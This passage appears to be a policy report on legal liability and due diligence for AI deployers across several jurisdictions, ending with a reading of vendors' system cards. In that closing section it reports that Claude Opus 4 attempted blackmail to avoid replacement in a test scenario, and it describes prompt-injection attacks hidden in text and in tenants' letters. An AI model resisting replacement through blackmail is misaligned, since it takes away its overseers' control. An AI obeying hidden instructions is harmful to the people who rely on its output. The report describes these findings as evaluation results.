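Few deployers of AI will be able to use section 39 itself, because it now applies to only a few offences, mainly breaches of official notices about unsafe goods and of safety regulations made under the Act, such as those on the fire resistance of furniture. It is no defence to a civil claim for a defective product, for which the same Act imposes strict liability. But the General Product Safety Regulations 2005 contain almost the same rule on reliance. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 also gives traders a due-diligence defence if they commit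 an offence by misleading consumers because of information someone else supplied.

The Food Safety Act makes a defence easier for some defendants to establish. A grocer that neither made nor imported a mislabelled cake can defend itself by showing that it was reasonable to rely on its supplier's checks, provided it had no reason to suspect a problem. A similar rule for AI would make a vendor's test report much more useful to a deployer.

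The Australian Consumer Law contains comparable defences in sections 207 and 208. A defendant can prove that it made a reasonable mistake of fact, including one caused by reasonable reliance on another person's information. Alternatively, it can prove that the contravention was due to someone else's act or default, an accident or another cause beyond its control, and that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. This wording is slightly more lenient than section 39's "all reasonable steps", and the sections do not list what a court must consider about verification.

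Both defences apply only to criminal prosecutions. A business sued under Australia's general ban on misleading or deceptive conduct can lose even if it took great care. It may avoid liability if it merely passed on someone else's information without endorsing it, as the High Court recognised in *Yorke v Lucas* (1985). A business whose chatbot answers customers in its name would find that hard to argue.

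### Leaving the checking to users

In Germany, Google tried an argument of this kind about AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. Two related publishers in Munich found that searching for one of their names with the German word for "scam" produced a summary that began "Yes" and described dishonest practices. Google's autocomplete had suggested the word. The summary connected the publishers to companies they had nothing to do with, and none of the web pages it cited made that connection.

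On 28 May, a regional court, LG München I (2026), granted most of the injunction the publishers wanted. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The judges treated the summary as Google's own statement because it combined and evaluated material from several pages and added claims that appeared in none of them.

Google argued that users could check the summary by following the links, and that they generally knew not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that this might be true but held that it did not remove Google's liability. The summary made sense on its own and showed no sign of being unreliable, so users had no reason to look further. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to read all the linked pages. Google could have compared the summary with its sources but had not done so, even after the publishers complained.

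Careful checking would not have given Google a complete defence, because the publishers sought an injunction to stop the statements, and this kind of injunction does not depend on fault. A claim for damages would normally require proof of fault. Google told The Decoder that the summaries are designed to "reflect" what is already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). The ruling is provisional, and Xpert.Digital (2026) reported that Google intends to appeal.

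It is unclear how far the reasoning extends to a company that buys its AI from a vendor. The judges relied partly on Google's control over the algorithms, which a travel agent that buys its chatbot lacks. But they also relied on Google's decision to introduce the AI and offer it to users, and the travel agent has made the same decision. The agent can also compare the chatbot's answer about baggage fees with the airline's published rules.

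A Canadian tribunal had already rejected similar arguments from a deployer. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a discount, and the airline called the bot a "separate legal entity" (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why the customer should have known to check one part of the airline's website against another.

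A trained employee with the original document is much more likely to catch an error than a member of the public who sees a confidently worded answer and a row of links. A deployer that relies on the public to check the answers therefore has a weak claim to have taken reasonable steps.

### Strict liability for defective products in the EU

A manufacturer's care matters much less under the EU's new Product Liability Directive. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026 to products that reach the market after that date. The directive covers software, including AI systems, whether customers install it or use it online, but exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

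The manufacturer of a defective product is liable, and so is the manufacturer of a defective component that went into it with the product manufacturer's consent. A foundation model developer could therefore be liable alongside the company that built a medical product on its model. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. A distributor becomes liable if it fails to name one of these companies, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked.

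A hospital that only uses the software is not liable under the Directive. It could become liable if it supplied the product to others under its own name, or if it substantially modified the product outside the original manufacturer's control and then made it available. A deployer that retrains a bought-in model and offers it to other organisations should therefore check whether it has become a manufacturer.

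A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's reasonably foreseeable use and how its ability to keep learning affects safety. If dosing software recommends ten times the right amount of a drug and a patient is injured, test results help the manufacturer only if they are evidence that the software was safe or did not cause the injury.

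Of the manufacturer's specific defences, the closest to a reasonable-steps defence applies if the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time made the defect impossible to discover, although member states can restrict this defence. The standard is objective. In a 1997 case about the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that it refers to the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whatever the manufacturer itself knew. A vendor would find it very hard to use this defence for invented facts in a language model's output, since the problem is well known in the industry. A manufacturer also usually cannot avoid liability by arguing that a defect appeared after the sale if a software update under its control caused it.

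The Directive also lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, if an injured patient presents enough facts to make a claim plausible. If the manufacturer does not disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules designed to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use.

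Another presumption helps patients when a model is hard to understand. The court must presume a defect, or its link to the injury, if the patient shows that it is likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving it, mainly because the technology is so complex. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions, but may be unable to if nobody can explain what the model did.

An injured patient may get more information from a vendor than the hospital that bought the product can. This is because the patient can ask a judge to order the vendor to disclose documents, while the hospital has only the rights given by its contract and any other laws that apply.

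The Directive does not cover many harms from AI. It compensates individuals for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data that they did not use professionally. It would not compensate a Rite Aid customer for humiliation alone, or a job applicant for unlawful discrimination. Claims against a careless deployer also fall under other laws, mostly national ones. The European Commission has withdrawn a proposal that would have made fault easier to prove in cases involving AI.

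### Colorado abandons its duty of care

In the United States, Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers of AI used in important decisions to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the state repealed it before it took effect. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that the replacement drops both that duty and the annual impact assessments.

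Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's new law on 14 May 2026, and it applies from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and insurance. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which contains the law's text, a developer must give its deployers a list of known limitations, the categories of training data as far as it knows them, and instructions for monitoring and human review. The developer must also tell deployers about material updates and whether it has withheld information they need for their own disclosures.

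A lender that refuses someone a loan with the help of such a tool must explain within 30 days what role the tool played. If the applicant asks, the lender must also identify the tool, its version, its developer and the kinds of personal data it used, but only as far as the developer has supplied this information. This limit partly protects a lender whose vendor breaks the rules and gives it nothing, whereas Australia's new transparency duty has no such allowance.

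The applicant can also ask for a person to reconsider the decision, where that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained, look at the primary evidence and not simply defer to the tool. They must also have enough information to understand the tool's limitations and the main factors behind its output. The developer does not have to reveal trade secrets for this purpose, but a lender may struggle to provide a proper review if the vendor cannot identify those factors.

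The new law does not turn these steps into a defence. Complying with it does not excuse a breach of any other law, and neither does the fact that an automated tool influenced the decision. In a discrimination case, the court must divide fault between the developer and the deployer according to how much each contributed. A deployer that tested the tool and trained its reviewers could argue for a smaller share. The law also voids contract terms that would make one of them cover liability for the other's part in the discrimination.

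Only the attorney general can enforce the new disclosure and review duties, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. The rules were still in draft in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) said the attorney general had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but complained that this promise does not bind future enforcement.

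California's rules, which start on the same day, reward competent human review more directly. They apply only when a tool substantially replaces human decision-making. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a decision falls outside them if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. An employer whose managers approve every recommendation without reading it would still be covered.

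### The limits of Texas's NIST defence

A Texas law includes a defence that refers to guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency whose voluntary framework helps organisations manage AI risks. IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* reported that the law took effect on 1 January 2026. The protection the framework gives is easy to overstate.

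Under the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, a defendant is not liable if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways, such as testing the system or receiving feedback from someone who believes there is a violation. Discovery through an internal review also counts, but only if the defendant substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. This requirement does not apply to violations found through testing, and adopting a framework without looking for problems does not establish this defence.

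The Texas Act also presumes that a defendant used reasonable care, but this may make little difference to most deployers, because the Act's ban on discrimination covers only developing or deploying a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A worse outcome for one group is not enough to prove that intent. An employer that carelessly buys a biased hiring tool has probably not broken the Act, although it may have broken other discrimination laws.

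Good records are still useful in Texas because, after a complaint, the attorney general can demand the measures a company uses to evaluate its system, the system's known limitations and a description of how the company monitors it. The company then has 60 days to cure any violation the attorney general identifies. The penalty for a violation that cannot be cured is between $80,000 and $200,000.

### Reasonable efforts in American clinics

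Colorado's new law largely exempts healthcare providers that are subject to federal health privacy rules, but a separate federal rule covers many of them. That rule implements section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Since 1 May 2025, these providers have had to make "reasonable efforts" to identify tools that support decisions about patient care and use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool.

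When the Department of Health and Human Services issued the rule in 2024, it said it would judge a provider's efforts by factors including the provider's size and resources, whether the provider used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer had told it about possible discrimination, and whether it had a process for evaluating tools. A large hospital that altered a product would therefore have more to explain than a rural clinic that followed the instructions.

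The duty to identify tools suits a traditional risk calculator, which has a fixed list of inputs that a hospital can ask to see. It is harder to apply to a language model that reads a patient's whole record, because the record will usually contain the patient's age and sex even if nobody chose them as inputs. The notes may also mention race, so a vendor's statement that its model "does not use race" would not rule out an effect on the model's advice. The hospital could change these details in a set of test records and see whether the advice changes.

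## Company law, negligence and bank supervision

The UK offence of failing to prevent fraud can make a large company guilty even if its senior managers knew nothing about the fraud. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 created the offence, which took effect on 1 September 2025. A company counts as large if it has at least two of the following: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million and assets above £18 million. A company has a defence if it proves that it had reasonable fraud-prevention procedures or that it was reasonable to have none.

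### Fraud that involves an AI tool

The reasonable-procedures defence developed from the "adequate procedures" defence in section 7 of the Bribery Act. Lawyers worried that no jury would call procedures adequate once they had failed. In 2019 a House of Lords committee concluded that "adequate" should mean nothing stricter than reasonable in all the circumstances, and Parliament later used "reasonable" in the fraud offence.

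Few companies have tested the older defence before a jury. Skansen Interiors, a London refurbishment firm with about 30 employees, did so in 2018. It argued that its general policies on honesty and its ordinary financial controls were enough for a business of its size, but the jury convicted it. A company with a general policy on "responsible AI" but no check on what its sales staff tell a chatbot to say could have the same problem.

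An AI tool cannot commit the underlying fraud because it is not a legal person, so the prosecutor still has to find a dishonest human. Under the Fraud Act 2006, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a statement that they know is, or might be, untrue or misleading, in order to gain something or cause a loss. The Act covers lies that people tell to machines, such as a false income on an automated loan form, but has no equivalent rule for false statements that a machine generates.

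The person who commits the fraud may become involved only after the model has started misleading customers. Suppose an energy company's chatbot tells customers that a tariff has no exit fee when it does. At first nobody at the company knows, so nobody has committed fraud. Then a sales manager reads the complaints, notices that the mistake is raising sales and tells staff to leave it alone. A prosecutor could argue that the manager is using the chatbot to deceive customers for the company's benefit. The company would have to show what steps it had taken to prevent this, such as sending complaints about the chatbot to someone whose bonus does not depend on sales.

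Civil claims for deceit raise the same difficulty. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks a chatbot's false statement can support a claim even if no human reviewed it, as long as people were sufficiently involved in setting the chatbot's parameters or objectives, or in deploying it.

A deployer can also commit the offence through a vendor that is "associated" with it. The term covers employees, agents, subsidiaries and anyone else who performs services for or on behalf of the company. Home Office guidance excludes those who only provide services to the company, such as its external lawyers. A vendor that licenses a chatbot to an insurer is probably excluded too. A vendor that runs the chatbot, sells policies through it in the insurer's name and earns commission is more likely to be associated. If the vendor's staff knowingly wrote false claims into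 the chatbot's instructions, the insurer would need to show that it had vetted and supervised the vendor.

The offence may matter more to vendors. If a salesperson at a large vendor sends a UK hospital invented test results to win a contract, the vendor is guilty unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent that kind of fraud. An honest but badly designed test would not lead to a conviction, so the offence discourages fabricated evidence but does little about weak evidence.

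The Home Office recommends six elements for the procedures: senior management commitment, risk assessment, proportionate controls, due diligence, communication and training, and monitoring. A company that uses a chatbot could restrict who may change the chatbot's instructions, log each change and compare a sample of its answers with the real price list. These controls do not require access to the model. But they do not help if the fraudster is a senior manager acting within their authority, because the same Act then makes the company guilty of the fraud itself, and reasonable procedures are no defence to that.

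### What directors can take on trust

Directors seldom test an AI tool themselves. They read a paper from management, which may repeat a vendor's figures. Section 189 of Australia's Corporations Act protects directors who rely on information from employees, professional advisers, experts, other directors or board committees, if the subject is within that source's competence or authority. The director must rely on the information in good faith and after making "an independent assessment" of it, taking into account the director's knowledge of the company and the complexity of its structure and operations. A court then presumes that the reliance was reasonable unless whoever is suing the director proves otherwise.

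Bell (2026), in *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, doubted that this protection extends to a director who relies on an AI tool's output. Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, pointed out that the expert must be a person who gave or prepared the advice. An employee or adviser may use AI to prepare it, but the director may then need good grounds to believe that the employee or adviser is competent at using AI responsibly.

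A director could perhaps treat a report by the vendor's engineers as expert information, because the engineers are people. But they may understand the model well but know very little about the company's customers, and their employer has a financial interest in selling the model.

A board can delegate its powers to a person, but the Act gives it no power to delegate to an AI tool. Directors normally escape responsibility for a delegate's actions if they reasonably believed the delegate was "reliable and competent". Suppose an insurer's board delegates claims decisions to a manager, who lets a tool make them. Bell asked whether the board has then, in substance, delegated to the tool, which would leave the directors without that protection. It is also unclear whether the manager would have to be competent at handling claims, at using AI or at both.

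A director who makes no independent assessment loses the presumption in section 189 but has not necessarily broken the law, because the regulator still has to prove that the director was careless. In *ASIC v Bekier* (2026), a case about the casino company Star Entertainment, Justice Lee restated the general rule that directors may rely on management "without verification" unless they know, or should know, of facts that make this unsafe. *The role of AI in corporate governance* (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) describes the case as the first in Australia to deal with the use of AI in a board setting.

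Delaware, the legal home of most large US companies, has a more generous rule. Under section 141(e) of its corporation law, quoted in *AI In The C-Suite* (2026), directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on company records or on information from officers, employees and committees. They are also protected when they rely in good faith on outsiders whom they reasonably believe to be experts in the matter and whom the company selected with reasonable care. The section does not separately require an independent assessment.

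Suppose a consultant reports to the insurer's board that a claims tool is accurate. In Delaware, the directors would mainly need to show that they believed the report and that the company had chosen the consultant carefully. In Australia, they would also need to show what they did with the report.

In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), Delaware's Supreme Court held that the state's protection for directors who rely on experts can fail if the problem was so obvious that ignoring it was grossly negligent, whatever the expert advised. According to a commentary on Mondaq, AI is not a "person" under Delaware's rule, so a board has to rely on the people who use and validate the tool. As of May 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on a claim that directors failed to oversee AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026).

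### An independent assessment of an opaque model

Bell asked how directors could independently assess AI-generated advice if they cannot know the data or reasoning behind it, but did not settle the question. Requiring them to follow the model's reasoning would probably be too strict, because section 189 would then never protect anyone who relied on an opaque model. A director can rely on an actuary's estimate of future claims without redoing the calculations. But the actuary can explain the method and defend it under questioning, whereas a language model may give a false account of its reasoning, so the director needs some other way to check the model's advice.

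In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), the directors of the Centro property group had approved accounts that classified well over A$1 billion of short-term debt as long-term. Management and the auditors had missed the error too. The Federal Court held that the directors should have noticed it, because they knew about the debts and when they were due. Justice Middleton expected each director to take "a diligent and intelligent interest" in the information and to make further enquiries where it called for them. The directors needed to compare the accounts with what they already knew about the company, but they did not need to repeat the audit.

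A board can do the same with an AI tool. Suppose management tells the insurer's directors that only 2% of the tool's rejections are wrong, a figure from the vendor's own test. The directors know that many of their customers live near rivers and that complaints have doubled since the trial began. They could ask whether the vendor's test included flood claims. They could also ask experienced staff to reassess 300 of the rejected claims without seeing the tool's decisions. If the staff would have paid 30 of them, the error rate in the sample is 10%, and the directors have good reason to distrust the vendor's figure.

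Staff who championed the tool should not run that check. The directors would also have to read and question the results, since section 189 requires the assessment to be their own. No court has yet decided whether this would be enough.

Bell suggested that boards adopt a policy requiring management to tell them when it has used AI to prepare a report or recommendation, how it obtained the AI-generated information, how it checked that information and whether it considers it reliable. Without such a policy, a director could read a summary of a vendor's test report without realising that a language model had written it and left out the test's main limitation.

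A separate defence, the business judgment rule, protects directors who make an informed decision in good faith, have no personal interest in it and rationally believe that it benefits the company. They must have some reasoning for that belief, even if it is unconvincing. Bell thought it extremely doubtful that a director who simply adopts an AI tool's recommendation could use this defence. By contrast, directors who buy an opaque tool because it did well in a pilot have a reason for their decision, even if nobody can explain how the tool works.

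### The UK statement on harm from AI

Directors answer mainly to their company and its regulator. People harmed by an AI tool are more likely to sue the company or professional that used it, often for negligence. On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its final statement on how English law handles such claims. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers harm that nobody caused deliberately and concludes that existing law is mostly adequate to deal with it.

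The statement does not bind any court, but it is likely to be influential. Few AI cases have reached judgment, and Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. The taskforce's chair, Geoffrey Vos, is also the head of civil justice in England and Wales.

The legal test for professionals is whether they acted as a reasonable body of their profession would have done. Whittaker, who was in the expert group that supported the drafters, writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that a professional may be negligent for choosing an unsuitable model, not doing proper due diligence, or failing to test or validate the model's outputs effectively.

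A surveyor who values houses with a general-purpose chatbot could make all these mistakes. The chatbot may be unsuitable because it has no access to recent sale prices. If the surveyor chose a specialist product instead, due diligence would include finding out where its prices come from and how often the vendor updates them. The taskforce thinks that skipping these checks is especially likely to be negligent if the product is new or its provider untested. Before using the product for clients, the surveyor could test it on 50 local houses that sold recently. Even if the product passed, someone would need to check each valuation, since the next house may have subsidence that the product has no data on.

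The taskforce also expects professionals to understand the AI they use sufficiently well. That cannot mean knowing how an opaque model produces each answer. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, explains that even developers may not know how their machine-learning software works. Courts are therefore likely to focus on its training data and on tests of its outputs. A negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the software's failure difficult to predict.

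Relying on that possibility is risky for a deployer that has kept poor records. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), a seaman claimed that noise on the company's ships had damaged his hearing. The company had never measured the noise. The Court of Appeal held that judges should view a claimant's evidence generously, and the defendant's critically, if the defendant's breach of duty made the facts hard to prove. According to Mandagere, the taskforce suggests that judges could do the same in AI cases, for example if a professional should have recorded why they trusted an output but did not. Judges could also view a vendor's evidence critically if the vendor should have made its product record inputs but did not.

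Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) recommends that clinicians record why they chose a diagnostic tool, what prompt they gave it, how they applied the output to the patient and why they agreed with it. Keeping this record is sensible for a suspected cancer, but doing so for every routine note would take up much of the time that an AI scribe saves.

Experiments could fill some gaps in the evidence. An expert could give the tool the same scan with different settings or safeguards and see whether it still misses the tumour. This test works only if someone can still run the version the hospital used, and often only the vendor can. If scientific evidence cannot establish what would have happened without the defendant's carelessness, a court might accept proof that the carelessness materially increased the risk. English courts have so far confined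 that approach to personal injury.

### Liability for not using AI

A professional could also be negligent for not using AI. The taskforce's examples include a radiologist who fails to use a system that could have detected a cancer, and a solicitor who does not advise a client to consider using AI to review a large volume of documents.

A&O Shearman questions how far this goes, because a professional can often do a task properly with any of several tools. It expects liability mainly where the choice of tool could make a major difference to the outcome. Even if a system finds more tumours on average than radiologists do in a published trial, a hospital may have good reasons to delay using it, such as older scanners or a patient population that the trial left out.

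The vendor's evidence therefore affects how well a hospital can defend a decision not to use a tool. A hospital that rejects a tool because the vendor would not say which scanners it had tested has a documented reason. If the vendor had published convincing results for the hospital's own model of scanner, the hospital would find it harder to justify doing nothing.

### The hospital that stays liable for its supplier

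Some deployers can take every reasonable step and still be liable because they owe a non-delegable duty. Anyone who owes such a duty stays liable even when a contractor performs the task carelessly. Hospitals owe this kind of duty to their patients. In *Woodland v Swimming Teachers Association* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that a local authority could owe one to a pupil who suffered a serious brain injury in a school swimming lesson run by contractors.

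The taskforce added a discussion of these duties to its final statement, using the example of an NHS trust that buys a diagnostic tool from an outside developer. As A&O Shearman describes the example, the trust could be liable for harm from a fault in the tool even if it had taken all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. The taskforce's reason, according to Mandagere, is that diagnosis is an integral part of the healthcare the trust has taken responsibility for providing.

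A trust could contest this with *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), in which a carelessly made metal tool splintered and injured a worker's eye. The House of Lords held that the employer was not liable for the manufacturer's carelessness, because it had bought the tool from a reputable supplier and could not have discovered the fault. Parliament reversed that rule for workplace equipment in 1969, but the change protects employees, not patients. The taskforce's reasoning is persuasive for software that reads scans and reports a diagnosis, because that software does part of the trust's own job, but less so for software that only types up a doctor's words, which is closer to the metal tool.

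A non-delegable duty requires its holder to ensure that whoever does the work takes reasonable care, but it does not guarantee that treatment will succeed. If an AI tool misses a tumour that no careful developer could have trained it to find, the patient may have no claim in negligence against either the trust or the developer.

Smaller providers may owe the same duty. The Court of Appeal held in *Hughes v Rattan* (2022) that the owner of a dental practice owed it to a patient treated by self-employed dentists. A GP practice like the one that recorded the false diabetes diagnosis could therefore be liable even if it had vetted its supplier carefully.

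The trust can try to recover some of the money from the developer. Shoosmiths' *New tech old law part 2* expects it to consider a claim under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, which lets a court divide the cost between those responsible for the same damage. If the trust pays the patient £400,000 and the court finds the developer 70% responsible, the trust recovers £280,000. But the claim can succeed only if the developer is also liable to the patient, and the developer's contract with the trust may limit what it has to pay. Records of careful testing would help the trust, as they would in a dispute over how to divide compensation under the GDPR.

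### Why foundation model developers are less exposed

A negligence claim is more likely to succeed against the developer of a narrow medical tool than against the company whose general-purpose model the tool runs on. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce thinks the developer of a scan-reading tool may owe patients a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to detect. A foundation model developer is unlikely to owe that duty for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested.

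The difference comes mostly from foreseeability. A vendor of software for reading chest scans knows what it is for, who will use it and what happens if it misses something, whereas a vendor of access to a general-purpose model may have customers who write adverts, check contracts and summarise hospital letters. English judges are also reluctant to impose a duty of care towards an unlimited class of people.

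That protection should shrink as particular uses become common. A developer that advertises its model to hospitals would struggle to call hospital use unforeseeable. The protection is weaker still if the developer deals directly with the public, with no deployer in between, as in *Raine v OpenAI*, a Californian case that Mandagere describes. A family allege that ChatGPT contributed to their son's suicide and that OpenAI owed vulnerable users a duty to put safeguards in place. OpenAI responds that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than a hundred times.

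Autonomy also increases the risk for developers. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's view that a developer, a deployer or both would very probably be liable for harm from an AI system acting autonomously, unless that kind of act was unforeseeable. But a developer is unlikely to be liable for misuse by criminals unless the AI was obviously dangerous, or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse.

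Strict liability does not fill the gap in the UK either. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical product, such as a robot, while the EU's new directive covers software sold on its own. The Law Commission is reviewing the UK position. A&O Shearman describes application developers as part of a "squeezed middle" because they may be liable to the people their products harm but unable to pass the cost on to the foundation model developer.

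The taskforce suggests that a developer is more likely to have taken on a duty of care if it has issued updates to address risks of harm, which could discourage vendors from fixing problems. A&O Shearman finds this surprising but expects the effect to be small, because a vendor that leaves a known fault unfixed risks more injuries and a stronger case against it.

### How a bank checks a model it cannot open

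Banks have more experience than most deployers in buying models whose workings the vendor keeps secret. On 17 April 2026 three US agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk management. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) accepts that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but the agencies still expect a bank to apply the same principles as it would to its own models. Sound practice includes understanding the vendor model's design, development data and performance, having someone inside or outside the bank validate the model, and monitoring its results.

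Suppose a bank buys a model that predicts which borrowers will default, and the vendor will not reveal the code. The bank can ask the vendor what kind of loans it used to build the model and how well the model performed. Staff who had no part in choosing the model can then run it on 10,000 of the bank's old loans, using only what the bank knew when it made them. If the model predicts 200 defaults and 320 borrowers defaulted, it underestimates the risk for this bank. The staff can look for the cause by comparing groups of borrowers, and may find that most of the missed defaults were by self-employed people.

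They can also change one input at a time. If lowering only a borrower's income reduces the predicted risk, something is probably wrong. The agencies suggest that, for some models, comparing them with other models or using "interpretability measures" may be more practical than evaluating the theory behind the design. A bank that still wants to use the product can adjust its predictions upwards, which the industry calls an overlay, or avoid using it for self-employed applicants. It then has to keep comparing predictions with results, because an economic downturn or a change in its customers could make the model less accurate.

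The agencies want these checks to amount to "effective challenge". The people who carry them out need enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to get changes made.

The 2026 guidance puts less pressure on vendors than the 2011 guidance did. In 2011 the agencies wrote that vendors should provide test results showing that their products work, and should state clearly where using them could cause problems. They also told banks to plan for the loss of a vendor's model. The 2026 section on vendors describes what the bank should understand but does not list what the vendor should hand over. A bank that asks for test results can no longer cite supervisory guidance telling vendors to supply them.

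The guidance is also not enforceable, and the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they may still act against unsafe practices or legal breaches that result from poor model management. A bank therefore cannot treat compliance as a legal defence, but records of the checks would be useful evidence in a dispute about whether it had been careful.

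### Generative AI and the OECD's alternative

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from SR 26-2 because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC, which supervises national banks, repeats the exclusion in *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026). SR 26-2 still covers other kinds of AI, such as a machine-learning model that scores loan applications. A bank must decide for itself what controls are appropriate for generative tools under its general risk management.

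American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the agencies left these tools out because the technology changes too quickly for a fixed framework, and that banks still have to govern them. This reading is closer to the wording of the guidance than the view, held by many commentators, that regulators were stepping back. But it gives a bank little detail about what its supervisor would consider sufficient.

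Some of the methods would work poorly for language models anyway. A bank can eventually check a credit model against which borrowers defaulted, but no later event shows whether a chatbot explained a mortgage correctly. The bank has to compare the answer with the mortgage terms, and someone has to decide what counts as an error. The vendor may also change a language model every few months, before the bank has finished checking the previous version.

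The OECD's voluntary guidance on responsible AI covers generative tools and follows the six steps the organisation recommends for due diligence in any industry: adopt a policy, identify harms, prevent or reduce them, track the results, tell people what was done, and help put right any harm the company caused or contributed to. A company that buys a harmful product should use whatever influence it has over the supplier, and consider ending the relationship if that fails. The supplier remains responsible for its own part in the harm.

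The OECD also takes a broader view of harm than the US bank agencies, which define model risk in terms of financial consequences. If a lender's chatbot wrongly tells disabled applicants that they do not qualify for a loan, the lender may lose very little money. Under the OECD's approach, the lender should still look for that harm before launching the chatbot, and ask the vendor whether other customers have seen it.

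## What vendors' published documents contain

A deployer can read what its vendor has published before asking the vendor any questions. Most leading AI developers release a model card or system card with a new model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as short documents stating a model's intended uses and reporting how well it worked for different groups of people. A system card also covers the components around the model, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Developers use the two names loosely, and some cards now run to more than a hundred pages.

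### Reading a system card as a buyer

A housing association that wants a language model to summarise tenants' letters and flag urgent repairs can consult documents that vendors publish, such as the system card of about 120 pages that Anthropic released in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models have since replaced both, but the card is a useful example because *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed Claude 4 in its comparison of 13 developers.

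For intended uses, the card mostly refers readers to Anthropic's separate usage policy, which lists forbidden uses and sets conditions for some risky ones. The association could confirm that Anthropic allows its project, but not that the model would do the work well.

The card is most informative about failures. In one invented scenario, Opus 4 learned from emails that another model would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It attempted blackmail in 84% of trials. That result matters little for a tool that only summarises letters. Anthropic also ran a more relevant test, in which Opus 4 came across text containing hidden instructions while operating a computer. The model alone stopped 71% of these attacks, and the model and its safeguards together stopped 89%. A tenant could hide in a letter an instruction to mark every repair as urgent, and an association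 that has read the card would need a plan for that.

Anthropic describes its tests in enough detail to show roughly what it did, but the association could not repeat most of them. Wan and colleagues found that developers test their flagship models extensively but often reveal too little about their methods for outsiders to reproduce the results.

The card has no results for summarising tenants' letters or any task very close to it. One of Anthropic's tests for discrimination used a standard set of questions about social stereotypes. A good score on those questions would not show whether the model leaves out more details when a tenant writes in poor English. Developers of the most advanced models rarely report even general scores on tests of fairness, privacy and similar qualities, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

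Anthropic describes its training data briefly, listing public information from the internet up to March 2025, data from other companies and paid contractors, data from users who agreed to share it, and data Anthropic generated itself. European privacy regulators may expect an assessment of whether a model was trained lawfully, and this list would provide little basis for one.

The card also contains little about later changes, because it describes the models at release. Anthropic puts a date in the technical name of each version, so a customer that connects to the model directly can check whether it is still using the version it tested. The association would probably buy a finished product from an application developer and might never see that name. It would also need the developer's own documents, since Anthropic's card cannot cover the instructions, screens and checks that the developer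 adds.

### A hundred questions for 13 developers

Wan and colleagues' index shows how much other developers publish. A developer gets one point for each of 100 kinds of information it publishes. Of these, 34 concern the resources that went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 the model and its release, and 36 what happens once people use it. Seven companies prepared reports on their flagship models, and the researchers gathered the information on the other six, including Anthropic.

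The average score was 40.69. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78, and IBM's 95 was the highest score in the three years of the index. Among the best-known vendors, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36, so they typically failed to adequately disclose almost two thirds of what the researchers looked for. Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15.

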